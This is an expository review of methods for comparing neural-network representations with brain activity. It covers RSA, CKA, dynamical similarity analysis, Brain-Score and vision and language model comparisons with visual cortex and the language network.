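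Nobody knows whether brains distribute variance this unevenly. If they do, two people's brains might match mainly in the features that are easy to compute, and a model that misses the hard features entirely could match one person's brain as well as another person's brain does. Likewise, the networks trained on several easy features matched the hard-feature networks better than those networks matched each other, but could not solve the hard tasks.

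### Features that vary together

The two features in these experiments were independent by design. In photographs, many features occur together, so two systems can respond to different features and still arrange the images similarly. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of one system that represents only how objects reflect light and another that represents only their shape. Light bulbs resemble glossy balloons in both respects and differ from dogs in both. With enough such objects in the image set, the two systems' tables of distances will match.

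A simulation with points in a plane shows how much the correlation between two systems' similarity matrices can depend on the stimuli. In one system, the similarity between two stimuli depended on the distance between them, and in the other it depended on the angle between their directions from the origin. When the stimuli formed two clusters centered on (1, 8) and (8, 1), which are far apart and lie in different directions, the matrices were highly correlated. With centers at (1, 1) and (8, 8), which are just as far apart but lie in the same direction, the correlation was low, even though neither system had changed.

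Dujmović and colleagues then added a confound to photographs from ten categories, such as ships and dogs. Each photograph received a single colored pixel whose position indicated the category. A network trained on the altered photographs classified them perfectly, but without the pixel it did little better than guessing. A network trained on the original photographs ignored the pixel. The two networks therefore relied on different features.

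The researchers had chosen the pixel positions so that the distances between them followed the distances between categories in the ordinary network. On images with the pixel, the RSA score between the two networks was about as high as between two ordinary networks. It was much lower when the distances between pixel positions were unrelated or inversely related to those in the ordinary network, although the networks in those cases also classified the altered photographs perfectly. On images without the pixel, all the scores were low.

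The team repeated this with recordings from macaque IT, using 3,200 images from eight categories and a white patch of 5 by 5 pixels. Networks that relied entirely on the patch matched the monkeys' responses as well as networks trained on natural photographs did, provided the patch positions followed the distances between categories in those responses. For human IT, they used a well-known set of 92 images and placed the pixels without consulting the brain data. They put the pixels for animate categories near each other and away from those for inanimate ones, with faces and bodies grouped within the animate categories. This arrangement equalled the score of a network trained on natural images, while random positions gave a significantly lower score.

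The human result is more worrying, because categories in real image sets also form hierarchies. Cats and dogs are likely to resemble each other in shape, color and texture more than either resembles a ship, so a network that relied on any one of these features could reproduce the broad arrangement. But the monkeys and people had seen the original images, without patches or pixels. The experiments show that a good score requires little more than the right arrangement of categories, but they don't show that confounds produced the scores in published studies. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that finding the confounds in natural images remains a challenge.

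Malhotra and Bowers found direct evidence that image backgrounds are one confound in the standard IT dataset. They tested the usual regression on 168 pairs of images, each pair showing the same object from the same viewpoint on two different backgrounds. When the network and the monkey had seen different backgrounds, the explained variance fell by more than half for the four networks tested. This undermines using the score to measure object recognition. It is weaker evidence that the networks and IT rely on different features, because if IT neurons respond to backgrounds as well as objects, even a perfect model of IT would do worse when given the wrong background.

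Some researchers would reply that the arrangement of responses is the representation, so two systems with the same geometry represent the world in the same way by definition. The networks that rely on a pixel would then count as similar to the brain, but only for some sets of images. The definition would also leave out what many neuroscientists want to know, such as whether an area responds to shape or to shine.

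### How far better stimuli help

A more practical reply is to choose stimuli that separate the features. The review *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) accepts that confounded natural images can lead researchers to overestimate alignment, and suggests "controversial stimuli". Researchers synthesize these images, or select them from a large collection, so that two models represent them as differently as possible. Dujmović and colleagues also recommend them, and their results support the idea, since removing the pixel was enough to reveal the difference between the networks.

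Researchers can separate features without knowing what they are by using a network to find the ones it relies on. They start with a photograph from one category and adjust it until the network's last hidden layer responds almost as it does to a target photograph from another category. The adjustment adds the features of the target that the network uses, while features it ignores can stay as they were. If a second network relies on other features, it won't respond to the altered image as it does to the target. Using this technique, *If you've trained one you've trained them all* (2022) found that networks with different architectures were much less similar than they had appeared with ordinary photographs. The similarity was higher when the networks had been trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to an image.

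In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025), Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich repeated the test with four similarity measures and three image collections. On the altered images, more resistant networks were more alike in all three collections. On ordinary photographs, the pattern held consistently only for ImageNet with its full 1,000 categories. Even there, the more resistant networks agreed less often on what a picture showed, although their last hidden layers were more alike. The disagreement came from the final classification layer, and retraining that layer made the predictions more similar.

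Researchers can also correct the scores instead of changing the images. Two networks may look alike only because both respond similarly to similar images. *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks* (2022) adjusts CKA for the similarity among the inputs. After the correction, two networks with random weights scored 0.43, much lower than the score for a pretrained network and its fine-tuned version. But the correction would probably miss a single planted pixel, which hardly changes how similar two photographs are, and features such as shape, which simple pixel comparisons capture poorly.

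Better stimuli therefore work well when researchers can name the rival features or have explicit competing models, but they can't rule out a confound nobody has thought of. Separating the features also doesn't fix the problem of unequal variance, since the easy and hard features in Lampinen's experiments were already independent. Holding the easy feature constant would help. In the example with 100 minor directions, using only stimuli with the same easy value would raise the CKA with the hard-feature network from 0.10 to 0.74. But to do this, an experimenter would have to know which feature was dominating the comparison.

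### Rearranging the units

Some differences can't be detected with the geometric scores, whatever stimuli are used. In the square from the four-point example, the first unit separates A and B from C and D, and the second separates A and C from B and D. Rotating the square by 45 degrees gives a first unit that responds only to A and D, with opposite signs, and a second that responds only to B and C, also with opposite signs. The rotation changes what each unit does but not the distances between the stimuli, so RSA with Euclidean distances, CKA and Procrustes all give perfect scores when the two squares are compared.

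Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can produce such a difference in practice in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, a workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML. They trained small convolutional networks, each with 800 units in its last hidden layer, to recognize handwritten digits. For half of the networks, they added a term to the training loss that pulled together the responses of units that responded most to the same digit and pushed apart the responses of units that responded most to different digits. The units in these networks specialized in single digits, while those in ordinary networks usually responded to several.

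To measure this, the team treated each unit as a point, whereas the usual approach treats each stimulus as a point. A unit's position depends on its responses to the stimuli, so units with similar responses lie close together. The team then compared two networks by finding the matching between their units that best preserves the distances among these points. The resulting Gromov–Wasserstein score is 1 when the two arrangements are identical.

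The table gives the average similarity to ordinary networks, from 20 training runs of each type.

| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialist units |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein | 0.958 | 0.502 |

None of the differences in the first three rows was statistically significant, but the networks did differ in how they reached their answers. Bertram and colleagues estimated how much each hidden unit contributed to the choice of each digit, and found less overlap between digits in the specialist networks (0.41 against 0.46). Units for the same digit were also more strongly connected to each other in the convolutional layer.

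The evidence for a difference in behavior is weaker. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks averaged 31.8% correct and the specialist networks 28.2%. This gap was significant only when the team averaged over several levels of blur, not at any single level. The specialist networks were also slightly worse on sharp digits, at 98.3% against 98.6%, so the two groups weren't perfectly matched. The added term left the similarity scores unaffected only up to a certain strength. When the researchers made it five times stronger, RSA fell to 0.90.

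They also drew samples of about 100 neurons from recordings of mouse retina and visual cortex. The neurons were either spread across the whole range of response types or taken from ten tight groups of similar neurons. Most similarity scores against the full population were about equally high for both kinds of sample. In the retina, where the groups correspond to known cell types, the CKA was 0.97 for the spread-out sample and 0.98 for the grouped one. A study that recorded only a few cell types could therefore get nearly the same score as one that recorded them all.

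Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that the geometric measures were never meant to establish that two circuits are the same. The experiment shows that adding one term to ordinary training can change a network's organization without changing the scores. The added term also changed how sharply each unit was tuned and how the units were connected, so the experiment doesn't show which of these changes caused the other differences. The Gromov–Wasserstein score has not yet been tested on circuits with known differences.

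### Different geometry, same dynamics

In recurrent networks, activity at one moment helps determine activity at the next, and the network computes through these changes. Maheswaranathan and colleagues (2019) found that recurrent networks could use the same dynamics to solve a task even when the geometry of their activity differed.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose a network with two units cycles through the states (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and a second network cycles through (3, 0), (0, 1), (−3, 0) and (0, −1). Each returns to its starting point after four steps, and either could serve as a counter. But the second cycle is three times as wide as it is high, so the CKA between the two is 0.78, the same as for the square and the rectangle. If we write each network's rule as a matrix that turns the current state into the next one, the matrices are

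A_X = [0, −1; 1, 0] and A_Y = [0, −3; 1/3, 0]

where the semicolon separates the rows. The entries differ, but A_Y is just A_X written in stretched coordinates, and the two matrices have the same eigenvalues. Mathematicians call two such systems conjugate, meaning that some reversible relabeling of states turns every step of one into a step of the other.

Ostrow and colleagues (2023) designed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) to detect this kind of match from recorded activity. In DSA, each row of the response matrix corresponds to a moment in time instead of a stimulus. The method has three steps.

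1. **Add the recent past to each row.** A single measurement is often not enough to predict the next one. If a unit's activity runs 1, 0, −1, 0 and repeats, a value of 0 can come before either −1 or 1. With the previous value included, the next value is always the previous one with its sign reversed. This delay embedding lets a linear rule describe the sequence. With enough delays, a linear rule can also approximate nonlinear dynamics.
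2. **Fit a linear rule.** Find the main directions of the enlarged matrix, keep a limited number of them, and use regression to find the matrix A that best predicts their values at the next moment. The method scales these directions to equal size, which turns both cycles in the example into circles.
3. **Compare the two rules.** Find the rotation or reflection Q that brings them closest together:

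DSA similarity = maximum over Q of the cosine between A_X and QA_YQᵀ

The matrix Q appears twice because a rule has an input and an output. From right to left, Qᵀ converts a state of X into the coordinates of Y, A_Y moves it one step forward, and Q converts the result back. *Comparing noisy neural population dynamics using optimal transport distances* (2024) describes this as the counterpart of the Procrustes fit. For the two cycles, the DSA similarity is 1. Without the scaling in the second step, it would be 0.78, because a rotation can't undo a stretch.

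DSA can also find differences that geometry misses. One network's activity may follow a path because of the network's own connections, while another's follows the same path because outside input drives it at every step. Their average activity is identical, but a small disturbance would develop differently in each. According to the same paper, Ostrow and colleagues showed that DSA can distinguish such systems. To do so, it needs the moment-to-moment variation, most of which researchers remove when they average responses over many repeats, as they often do. Two brain areas that passively follow a flickering light could then appear to have the same dynamics, because the rhythm comes from the stimulus.

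The result also depends on how many delays the researcher uses and how many directions they keep. *Dynamical similarity analysis can identify compositional dynamics developing in RNNs* (2024) used 33 delays spaced six time steps apart. For 100 units, that makes 3,300 columns, which is again many more than the data can support. Keeping fewer directions reduces this problem but may discard part of the dynamics.

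Bertram and colleagues' analysis of neural recordings suggests that this matters in practice. For five areas of mouse visual cortex responding to moving gratings, they compared samples of about 100 neurons with the full population from the same area. Average CKA ranged from 0.87 to 0.93 across the areas. Average DSA, scaled so that the full population would score 1, ranged from 0.33 to 0.88, and in several areas the scores varied a lot between samples. With natural films, average DSA was usually close to 1. A low DSA score between two brains might therefore reflect which neurons the electrodes reached, so researchers should first check how high an area scores when compared with itself.

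Later work has tried to make DSA faster and less dependent on the linear approximation. *Fast dynamical similarity analysis* (2025) speeds it up for large comparisons, and *Beyond DSA* (2026) bases the comparison on conjugacy. *Comparing Dynamical Models Through Diffeomorphic Vector Field Alignment* (2025) points out that DSA measures how far two systems are from being conjugate only if the fitted linear rules capture the true dynamics well. Its method, DFORM, skips the linear fit and looks for a smooth, possibly curved change of coordinates that makes one system's rule match the other's. This requires the rule itself, meaning the direction activity would move from any given state. Researchers can compute this for an artificial network, but for a brain they would first have to fit a model to the recordings, and the quality of the comparison would depend on how accurate that model is.

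## Comparisons of vision networks with monkey and human visual cortex

Later comparisons of trained vision networks with visual cortex have largely followed two studies from 2014. One used regression to predict the activity of monkey neurons, and the other used representational similarity analysis (RSA), mainly with human brain scans. Both found that networks that are good at recognizing objects also resemble inferior temporal cortex (IT).

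### The 2014 studies

For *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014), Yamins, Hong and colleagues showed two macaques 5,760 images of objects from eight categories, placed on unrelated backgrounds. They recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, the area that supplies most of IT's input.

The team drew thousands of small convolutional networks from a family with 57 adjustable settings, such as the number of layers (one to three). They picked about 2,000 networks at random, searched for another 2,000 that classified the objects accurately, and searched for 1,900 that predicted the IT recordings well. Accuracy correlated with IT prediction at 0.55 among the random networks and at 0.78 among those selected for accuracy. The most accurate networks predicted IT as well as the networks selected for predicting IT, although the search for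 accuracy had used no neural data.

If accuracy leads to better predictions, a more accurate network should predict IT better. The team therefore combined networks into a deeper one with four layers, using a separate set of images with different objects and backgrounds to choose its parts. This network matched IT's accuracy on the original images and explained 48.5% of the explainable variance at the median IT site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier model. Its next-to-last layer explained 51.7% of the variance in V4, more than its top or bottom layer did.

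Category information alone can't account for these predictions. A hypothetical model given the correct category of every object predicted IT less well than the network did, and explained almost nothing in V4. Yamins and colleagues concluded that pressure to recognize objects had directly shaped visual cortex. Their data show that, within this family of networks, selecting for better object recognition also selects for better prediction of IT. Their support for the conclusion about cortex is weaker, because they didn't test whether networks trained for some other purpose would predict IT as well.

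*Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation* (Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte, 2014) compared 37 model representations with human brain scans and with monkey recordings made by another group, using 96 pictures of isolated objects, animals, people and scenes. Most of the models had learned without category labels or had not learned at all. The main exception was the network by Krizhevsky and colleagues, which was trained on 1.2 million labeled photographs.

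The table gives their RSA scores, which use Kendall's rank correlation and so are generally lower than Spearman's correlation would give for the same data. The noise ceiling for human IT was between 0.26 and 0.48.

| Representation | Human IT | Monkey IT |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model with few or no labels | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| All 27 such models combined | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| Krizhevsky network, layer 7 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
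| Animate/inanimate classifier on layer 7 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Krizhevsky layers and classifiers, reweighted | 0.38 | 0.40 |

In IT, human and animal faces formed one cluster, and animate things were separate from inanimate ones. The models with little or no label training showed neither pattern, and the Krizhevsky network reproduced them only in part. To strengthen these patterns, the researchers used 884 other images to train three linear classifiers on the network's seventh layer, which separated animate from inanimate things, faces from everything else, and bodies from everything else. They then weighted the classifiers' outputs and the network's layers to match the distances in human IT, and tested the result on images left out of the fit.

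They report that this representation fully explained their IT data. But the noise ceiling was so wide that a score of 0.38 shows only that the data were too noisy to reveal any remaining difference. The animate/inanimate classifier produces a single number for each picture, yet it matched human IT about as well as the whole seventh layer did, so a large part of the score on these pictures depends on one broad division between categories. Dujmović and colleagues later used 92 of these pictures and got good scores from networks that relied on a planted pixel.

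The conclusion about labels has not held up well. The Krizhevsky network differed from its 2014 competitors in depth and amount of training as well as in its use of labels. Researchers have since trained deep networks on large sets of unlabeled images, a method known as self-supervised learning. *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (Conwell et al., 2021) found that these networks were among the best predictors of human visual cortex, along with networks trained on categories.

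### Brain-Score

Martin Schrimpf started Brain-Score as a doctoral project at MIT so that researchers could put many networks through the same tests. Anyone can upload a vision or language model, according to MIT Quest's *Brain-Score* page. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes the scores each vision model gets: one for each of the areas V1, V2, V4 and IT, a neural score that summarizes them, a behavioral score for how closely its answers match people's, and an overall average.

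The neural and behavioral scores count equally in the overall average, and the four brain areas count equally within the neural score, so each area contributes an eighth of the total. A network that improves by 0.08 in IT and stays the same elsewhere gains only 0.01 overall, and an equal drop in V1 would cancel that gain. The IT score is therefore a better measure of how well a network predicts IT than its overall rank, which may reflect differences in the other scores.

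Even within one area, small differences in rank mean little. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* found that Brain-Score's neural scores were fairly similar across the models it tested. The spread of IT scores that Han and colleagues found across networks is about as large as the shift caused by rewriting the top network's weights without changing its function. Two networks on the leaderboard could therefore have scores that far apart even if they computed the same function.

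The problem extends beyond Brain-Score and still images. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) compared a wide range of vision models with brain scans of people watching short videos, using both RSA and linear prediction. Many different models were effectively tied, and the researchers concluded that ranking models by these scores barely distinguishes them.

### What the training images contribute

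Ties on a leaderboard are hard to interpret because two networks may differ in architecture, training task and training images at once. *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024) used 224 models, selected so that one of these factors could vary while the others stayed constant. It compared the models with human visual cortex using 1.8 billion regressions and about 50,000 representational similarity analyses.

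Convolutional networks predicted brain activity about as well as transformers, and models trained on images alone did about as well as models trained to match images with text. The choice of training images had the largest and most consistent effect on prediction. The team also found clear differences among the representations of models with nearly equal scores, and suggested that the usual methods for linking models to brains may be too flexible. This is consistent with how flexible regression can be when a network has many dimensions.

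The result for training tasks differs from that of the group's 2021 study, in which tasks had clear effects. That study compared existing models more broadly, and models trained on different tasks often differ in their training images too. The later study's design is better suited to separating the effects of task and training images.

Other work also suggests that training images matter. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, the Taskonomy family of networks consistently did worse than all the others. These networks were trained on pictures of building interiors, although their training tasks, such as estimating depth, were also unusual. *An ecologically motivated image dataset for deep learning yields better models of human vision* (2021) points out that the standard training set, ImageNet, has 120 breeds of dog among its 1,000 categories but no category for humans, while human visual cortex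 has several regions that respond most strongly to faces or bodies. The researchers assembled over 1.5 million images in 565 categories that matter more to people. Networks trained on these images predicted activity in higher visual areas better than networks trained on ImageNet did.

Whether architectures score nearly equally depends on how researchers compare networks with brains. In *Conclusions about Neural Network to Brain Alignment are Profoundly Impacted by the Similarity Measure*, Soni, Srivastava and colleagues (2024) applied different measures to the same models and recordings. The choice of measure changed which models ranked highest and which network layer best matched each brain area. They concluded that common claims about which networks are most like the brain are weakly supported.

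*Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025) shows that the choice of measure can also affect which part of the brain networks seem to match. The ventral stream runs through IT and supports object recognition. The dorsal stream is more involved in space and action, and the lateral stream in motion and social scenes. A linear readout of standard vision models predicted all three about equally well, scoring 0.18 for the ventral and lateral streams and 0.23 for the dorsal.

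The researchers also used a measure of their own, sparse component alignment, which is sensitive to how individual units or components respond. With it, the ventral score was 0.19, but the dorsal and lateral scores fell to about 0.05, close to those of an untrained network. If this measure is right, networks trained to recognize objects match the ventral stream, the pathway for recognizing objects, better than the other two, and the linear readout did not show this difference. But both measures can be right, since they capture different properties. The dorsal stream may contain much of the same information as the networks, organized differently across its neurons.

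Reweighting a network's features can also hide differences. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) compared nine architectures with human IT. Training raised the explained variance by 57%, and fitting the features to the brain data raised it by a further 124%. Fitting contributed more than training because the networks contained suitable features, but not in the proportions found in IT.

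### Do better networks still predict the brain better?

The correlation that Yamins and colleagues found suggested that progress in computer vision would automatically produce better models of the brain. Brain-Score results rose with accuracy on ImageNet but leveled off among the most accurate models, according to the review of earlier work in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*.

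Linsley and colleagues reported in 2023 that the trend had reversed, with networks becoming worse models of IT as their ImageNet accuracy increased. *Object Recognition*, a later Vision Sciences Society conference abstract, cites that work for the weaker claim that recent networks predict IT no better than networks from a decade ago. It proposes that training images and objectives closer to those of biological vision would help.

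Using a measure tied more closely to recognition, the decision variable study also found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to monkeys. For a choice between two categories, a linear classifier gives each image a number that reflects how strongly the brain's or network's activity favors one category over the other. The score is the correlation between two systems' numbers across images, which shows whether the same images are easy or hard for both. Networks were about as similar to one another as monkeys were to one another, but networks and monkeys were less similar. Neither training on larger datasets nor training networks to resist misleading changes to images improved the match with monkeys.

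Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026), in *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, found a plateau instead. They tested over 600 networks on eight datasets, which included electrode recordings from monkeys and human data from brain scans, MEG and EEG (voltages measured on the scalp). Most of the networks came from a controlled set in which the team had varied the size of the network and the amount of training separately. For each dataset, they fitted the curve

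S = E − A(X + 10^λ)^−α

where S is the noise-corrected prediction score and X is the number of training images, the number of weights or the amount of computation. The constant E is the level at which the score saturates, and α determines how quickly the score approaches it. If α were 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in X would halve the remaining distance to E, once X is large.

Scores rose with scale and then leveled off in every type of recording. Adding training images raised scores more than adding weights. Architecture mattered mainly when training was limited. With few images, CORnet-S, a recurrent network inspired by the visual pathway, scored well and transformers scored lower, but with more training the transformers caught up and could overtake it. This may explain why Conwell and colleagues found so little difference between architectures, since most widely used models are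 trained extensively.

Whether scores level off or decline probably depends on which networks a study compares and how. Gokce and colleagues scaled up similar networks in a controlled way, while the most accurate networks in other comparisons often differ from older ones in several ways. None of these studies supports the hope that networks will keep predicting IT better as they become more accurate. Their behavior, however, may keep becoming more like people's. According to EPFL's notice *New preprint* (2025), an earlier study by Gokce and Schrimpf found that this continued as networks were scaled up, while neural scores saturated.

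A plateau could mean that ordinary training can't make networks any more like visual cortex, or that the test can't detect further improvement. Gokce and colleagues tested the first possibility by continuing to train networks on brain data, alternating with the original object recognition task. For a small vision transformer, the average score rose only slightly, from 0.529 to 0.535, while accuracy on the original task fell from 78.3% to 76.9%. The improvement usually carried over to other datasets, including those from other types of recording, so it was not just a fit to one group of brains.

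Changing the regression had a larger effect than changing the network. Scores rose steadily as the team fitted the regression to more stimuli. The team also replaced the linear readout with one that uses attention to select what to read from the network and shares most of its weights across subjects. The new readout had less than a tenth as many weights, averaged across the datasets, and raised the score on the large macaque dataset of Papale and colleagues from 0.80 to 0.85. But the linear readout still scored higher on the MEG dataset and one of the EEG datasets, and the average over six datasets rose only from 0.516 to 0.527.

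A linear readout can score well below the noise ceiling because there are too few stimuli to fit the regression. For one set of human scans, the readout reached a noise-corrected score of 0.46, less than half of the possible correlation. But the fitted curves for four of the human datasets rise to 1.0 with unlimited stimuli, which would mean that the networks already contain everything needed to reach the ceiling. That extrapolation goes far beyond the data, so it doesn't establish that the networks are complete.

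Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026; preprint 2025) separated the effects of model size, training length and image type on the similarity between brains and DINOv3, a self-supervised vision transformer from Meta, in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*. They used versions with 21 million to 7 billion weights. They trained three otherwise identical versions on 10 million images each, one on everyday scenes, one on satellite views and one on microscope images of cells. They compared the networks with brain scans of eight people and MEG recordings of four.

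All three factors affected the match, and the largest models trained on the most human-centered images did best. Most of the improvement came early. The average correlation across voxels rose from 0.03 before training to 0.09 after it, and half of this increase came in about the first 2% of training, which covered about 800 million images. The gains from size and training are therefore compatible with the plateau that Gokce and colleagues found.

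The order in which the network came to match brain regions may be more informative than how well it matched them in the end. It came to predict early visual areas first and prefrontal areas last. Across the selected regions, the time to reach half of the final score correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1. Regions that took longer also tend to expand more between infancy and adulthood. This hints at a parallel with human development, but a network that learns simple features first would produce a similar order without developing as a child does.

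The team also found that early layers best predicted regions near V1 and later layers best predicted regions farther away, with a correlation of about 0.4. When they ranked regions by a published map of the cortical hierarchy instead of by distance, the correlation was only 0.13. *Brain Decodes Deep Nets* (2024) found that many models match the brain's hierarchy less well as they get larger, though the image-and-text model CLIP is an exception.

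### How many dimensions cortex and networks share

Networks with different designs might get similar scores because they share a few strong dimensions with cortex and the other dimensions barely affect the scores. To judge whether this is so, we need to know how many dimensions cortex uses.

In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) recorded about 10,000 neurons at a time in mouse V1 while the mice saw 2,800 natural images, each shown twice. Noise adds variance in every direction, so an ordinary eigenspectrum would overstate the dimensionality. The team therefore found the principal directions from the first showing and measured how much of the variance along each one recurred in the second, which on average excludes noise that differs between showings. The recurring variance along the n-th direction fell roughly as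 1/n.

They argued that this is close to the slowest decline possible for a smooth code, one in which a tiny change to the image causes only a tiny change in the response. Suppose the images vary in d properties and the variances fall as n^−α. There are about k^d different wave patterns with up to k ripples along each property, so the n-th pattern has about n^(1/d) ripples. The slope of a wave grows with its number of ripples, and the variance of the slope grows with the square of that number. The total variance of the slopes is therefore proportional to the sum of

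n^−α × n^(2/d)

over all n, which is finite only if α is greater than 1 + 2/d. For images that vary in one property, α must exceed 3. For four properties it must exceed 1.5, and for natural images, which vary in a great many, it need only be slightly above 1. When the team showed simpler images, the variances fell faster, as the argument requires.

Neither this result nor the power law that Gauthaman and colleagues found in people supports the idea that visual cortex compresses images into a few dozen dimensions. However, the later reanalysis of mouse data conflicts with the result in mice.

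Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked which of a network's dimensions also appear in other networks and in human brains. They discarded information about where in the image each feature appeared, then took the principal components of many layers, which gave over 200,000 components. A component's universality is the median accuracy with which other networks predict it by regression. Its brain similarity is the average accuracy with which brain scans of eight people predict it. Both measures use 872 photographs that all eight people had seen.

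Most components were specific to one network and had little in common with the brain. Nearly all the networks shared a small number of components, which were also the ones that the brain scans predicted best. The correlation between universality and brain similarity was 0.65 across 19 architectures and 0.68 across nine training tasks. Components with high variance tend to be more universal, but controlling for variance rank only reduced the correlations to 0.40 and 0.32, so variance explains only part of the relationship.

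Untrained networks also shared components, but these were much less similar to the brain. In the next-to-last layer of trained networks, the 100 most universal components grouped images by content, such as food, sports and animals. These components had an RSA score of 0.37 against written captions of the images, compared with 0.05 for the untrained networks' most universal components and zero for the trained networks' least universal ones. The components that trained networks share are therefore partly learned and represent more than brightness or edges.

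Chen and Bonner then reduced each network to its five or ten most universal dimensions and repeated an ordinary RSA comparison with visual cortex. The trained networks' scores stayed the same or rose slightly. This is a good explanation for why so many networks tie, but it doesn't mean that cortex and networks share only five dimensions. Suppose cortex has 10,000 directions with variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a model reproduces the first five exactly and none of the others. The model captures 23% of the variance, yet its CKA with cortex is 0.94. We can therefore learn very little about the other 9,995 directions from this kind of comparison.

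Chen and Bonner acknowledge that whether a dimension is universal depends on which networks one compares. Networks trained to count red pixels would share a dimension that has little to do with the brain. Nearly all the networks in their main comparisons had learned from similar photographs. In a preliminary test, networks trained on different kinds of images, including faces and places, still shared some dimensions, and these were again the most brain-like. This result fits the idea behind the Platonic representation hypothesis, but the shared dimensions could also reflect an efficient way to encode natural images.

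### The objection from psychology

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) argued in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* that benchmarks test the wrong thing, because they score a network on how well it predicts responses to a fixed set of images without testing which image features produce the predictions. Psychologists instead change one property at a time and measure the effect. Bowers and colleagues argued that networks account for almost none of the findings about human vision established by such experiments.

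For example, people identify objects mainly by shape, but when researchers gave a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, standard networks tended to classify it as an elephant. Bowers and colleagues also cite illusions, the way people group separate elements into a whole, and people's sensitivity to how the parts of an object fit together. They argue that if a network fails these tests but still gets one of the best brain scores, the score can't be measuring similarity to human vision. Malhotra and Bowers later applied the same reasoning to Brain-Score in the experiment on image backgrounds described earlier.

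*Limits to visual representational correspondence between convolutional neural networks and the human brain* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) compared 14 networks with human brain scans using RSA. Some networks fully captured the representation of real-world objects in lower visual areas, but none did so in higher areas. No network fully captured the representation of artificial objects in either lower or higher areas. People process both kinds of object with the same neural circuits, so a good model of those circuits should work for unfamiliar objects as well as familiar ones.

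The journal published many replies alongside the article. DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Brain-Score, objected that the critics offered no alternative model that can predict the response to any image. They argued that explaining each psychological effect with its own small model would fragment the field, and proposed adding the missing experiments to the shared benchmarks. Golan, Taylor and colleagues replied that deep networks are a language for stating hypotheses, so the failure of particular networks doesn't count against networks in general.

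Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos rejected both hype and pessimism about networks, noting that their limitations often disappear within a few years. The shape example partly supports this. In 2023 Google researchers reported a vision transformer with 22 billion weights that chose shape over texture in 87% of cases where the two conflicted, compared with about 96% for people. Linsley and Serre, by contrast, agreed that networks rely on different visual strategies from people and argued that the problem was getting worse as networks became more accurate. They thought better training data and learning methods could fix it.

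In their response, Bowers and colleagues accepted that deep networks will be important for modeling human vision, and most of the commentators accepted that psychological experiments should help to test them. They still disagreed about what a model is for and how to judge it. Golan and colleagues are right that no single failure rules out all networks, but by the same reasoning, a high score for one network is evidence about that network, not all networks. Even for that network, the objection to treating a high score as evidence of human-like vision still stands.

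Adding psychological experiments to Brain-Score would answer part of the criticism, provided researchers look at each experiment's result separately. If an illusion were one of 50 equally weighted behavioral tests, a network that failed it completely would lose at most 0.01 from its overall score.

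## Comparisons of language models with the human language areas

Language researchers adopted the regression method from vision research, along with the idea that a network's training task can reveal what a brain area does. In the most cited comparison, *The neural architecture of language* (2021), Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues tested 43 language models against recordings from the language network. This network is a set of frontal and temporal areas, mainly on the left side of the brain, that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of nonwords.

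### Scores at the noise ceiling

The simplest models were static word embeddings, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every context. The others were recurrent networks and transformers, including BERT and several versions of GPT-2. The recordings came from three earlier experiments. The team fitted an encoding model to each voxel, electrode or brain region on 80% of the stimuli and tested it on the rest. They estimated the noise ceiling by predicting one person's responses from other people's, then extrapolating to an unlimited number of people.

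The best model overall was GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI transformer with 1.5 billion weights.

| Recordings | Stimuli | People | Noise ceiling (correlation) | GPT-2 XL, share of ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans | 627 sentences in short written passages | 10 | 0.32 | about 100% |
| Electrodes on the brain's surface | 52 written sentences of eight words | 5 | 0.17 | about 100% |
| Brain scans | Eight spoken stories of about five minutes | 5 | 0.20 | 32% |

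A correlation of 0.32 corresponds to about 10% of the variance, so even a score of 100% of the ceiling leaves most of the recorded variation unexplained. Much of that unexplained variation is noise, but some may be consistent activity that differs from person to person, which this kind of ceiling doesn't include.

Models that were better at predicting the next word had higher brain scores, with a correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether one sentence follows from another, did not correlate with brain scores. Schrimpf and colleagues concluded that the brain's language system is optimized for prediction, which helps it extract meaning.

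They also tested untrained models with random weights. GPT-2 XL reached about 51% of the ceiling on average, while random word vectors with the same number of dimensions stayed below 15%. They suggested that the transformer architecture itself contributes to the match, much as evolution may give the cortex a structure that makes language easy to learn.

### How neighboring sentences leak the answer

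These scores depend on how researchers choose the test sentences. Schrimpf and colleagues assigned sentences to the training and test sets at random, so sentences from one passage could appear in both. In the passage experiments, each sentence was shown for four seconds, followed by a four-second gap. Brain responses recorded so close together tend to be similar, partly for reasons unrelated to language, such as changes in the reader's alertness.

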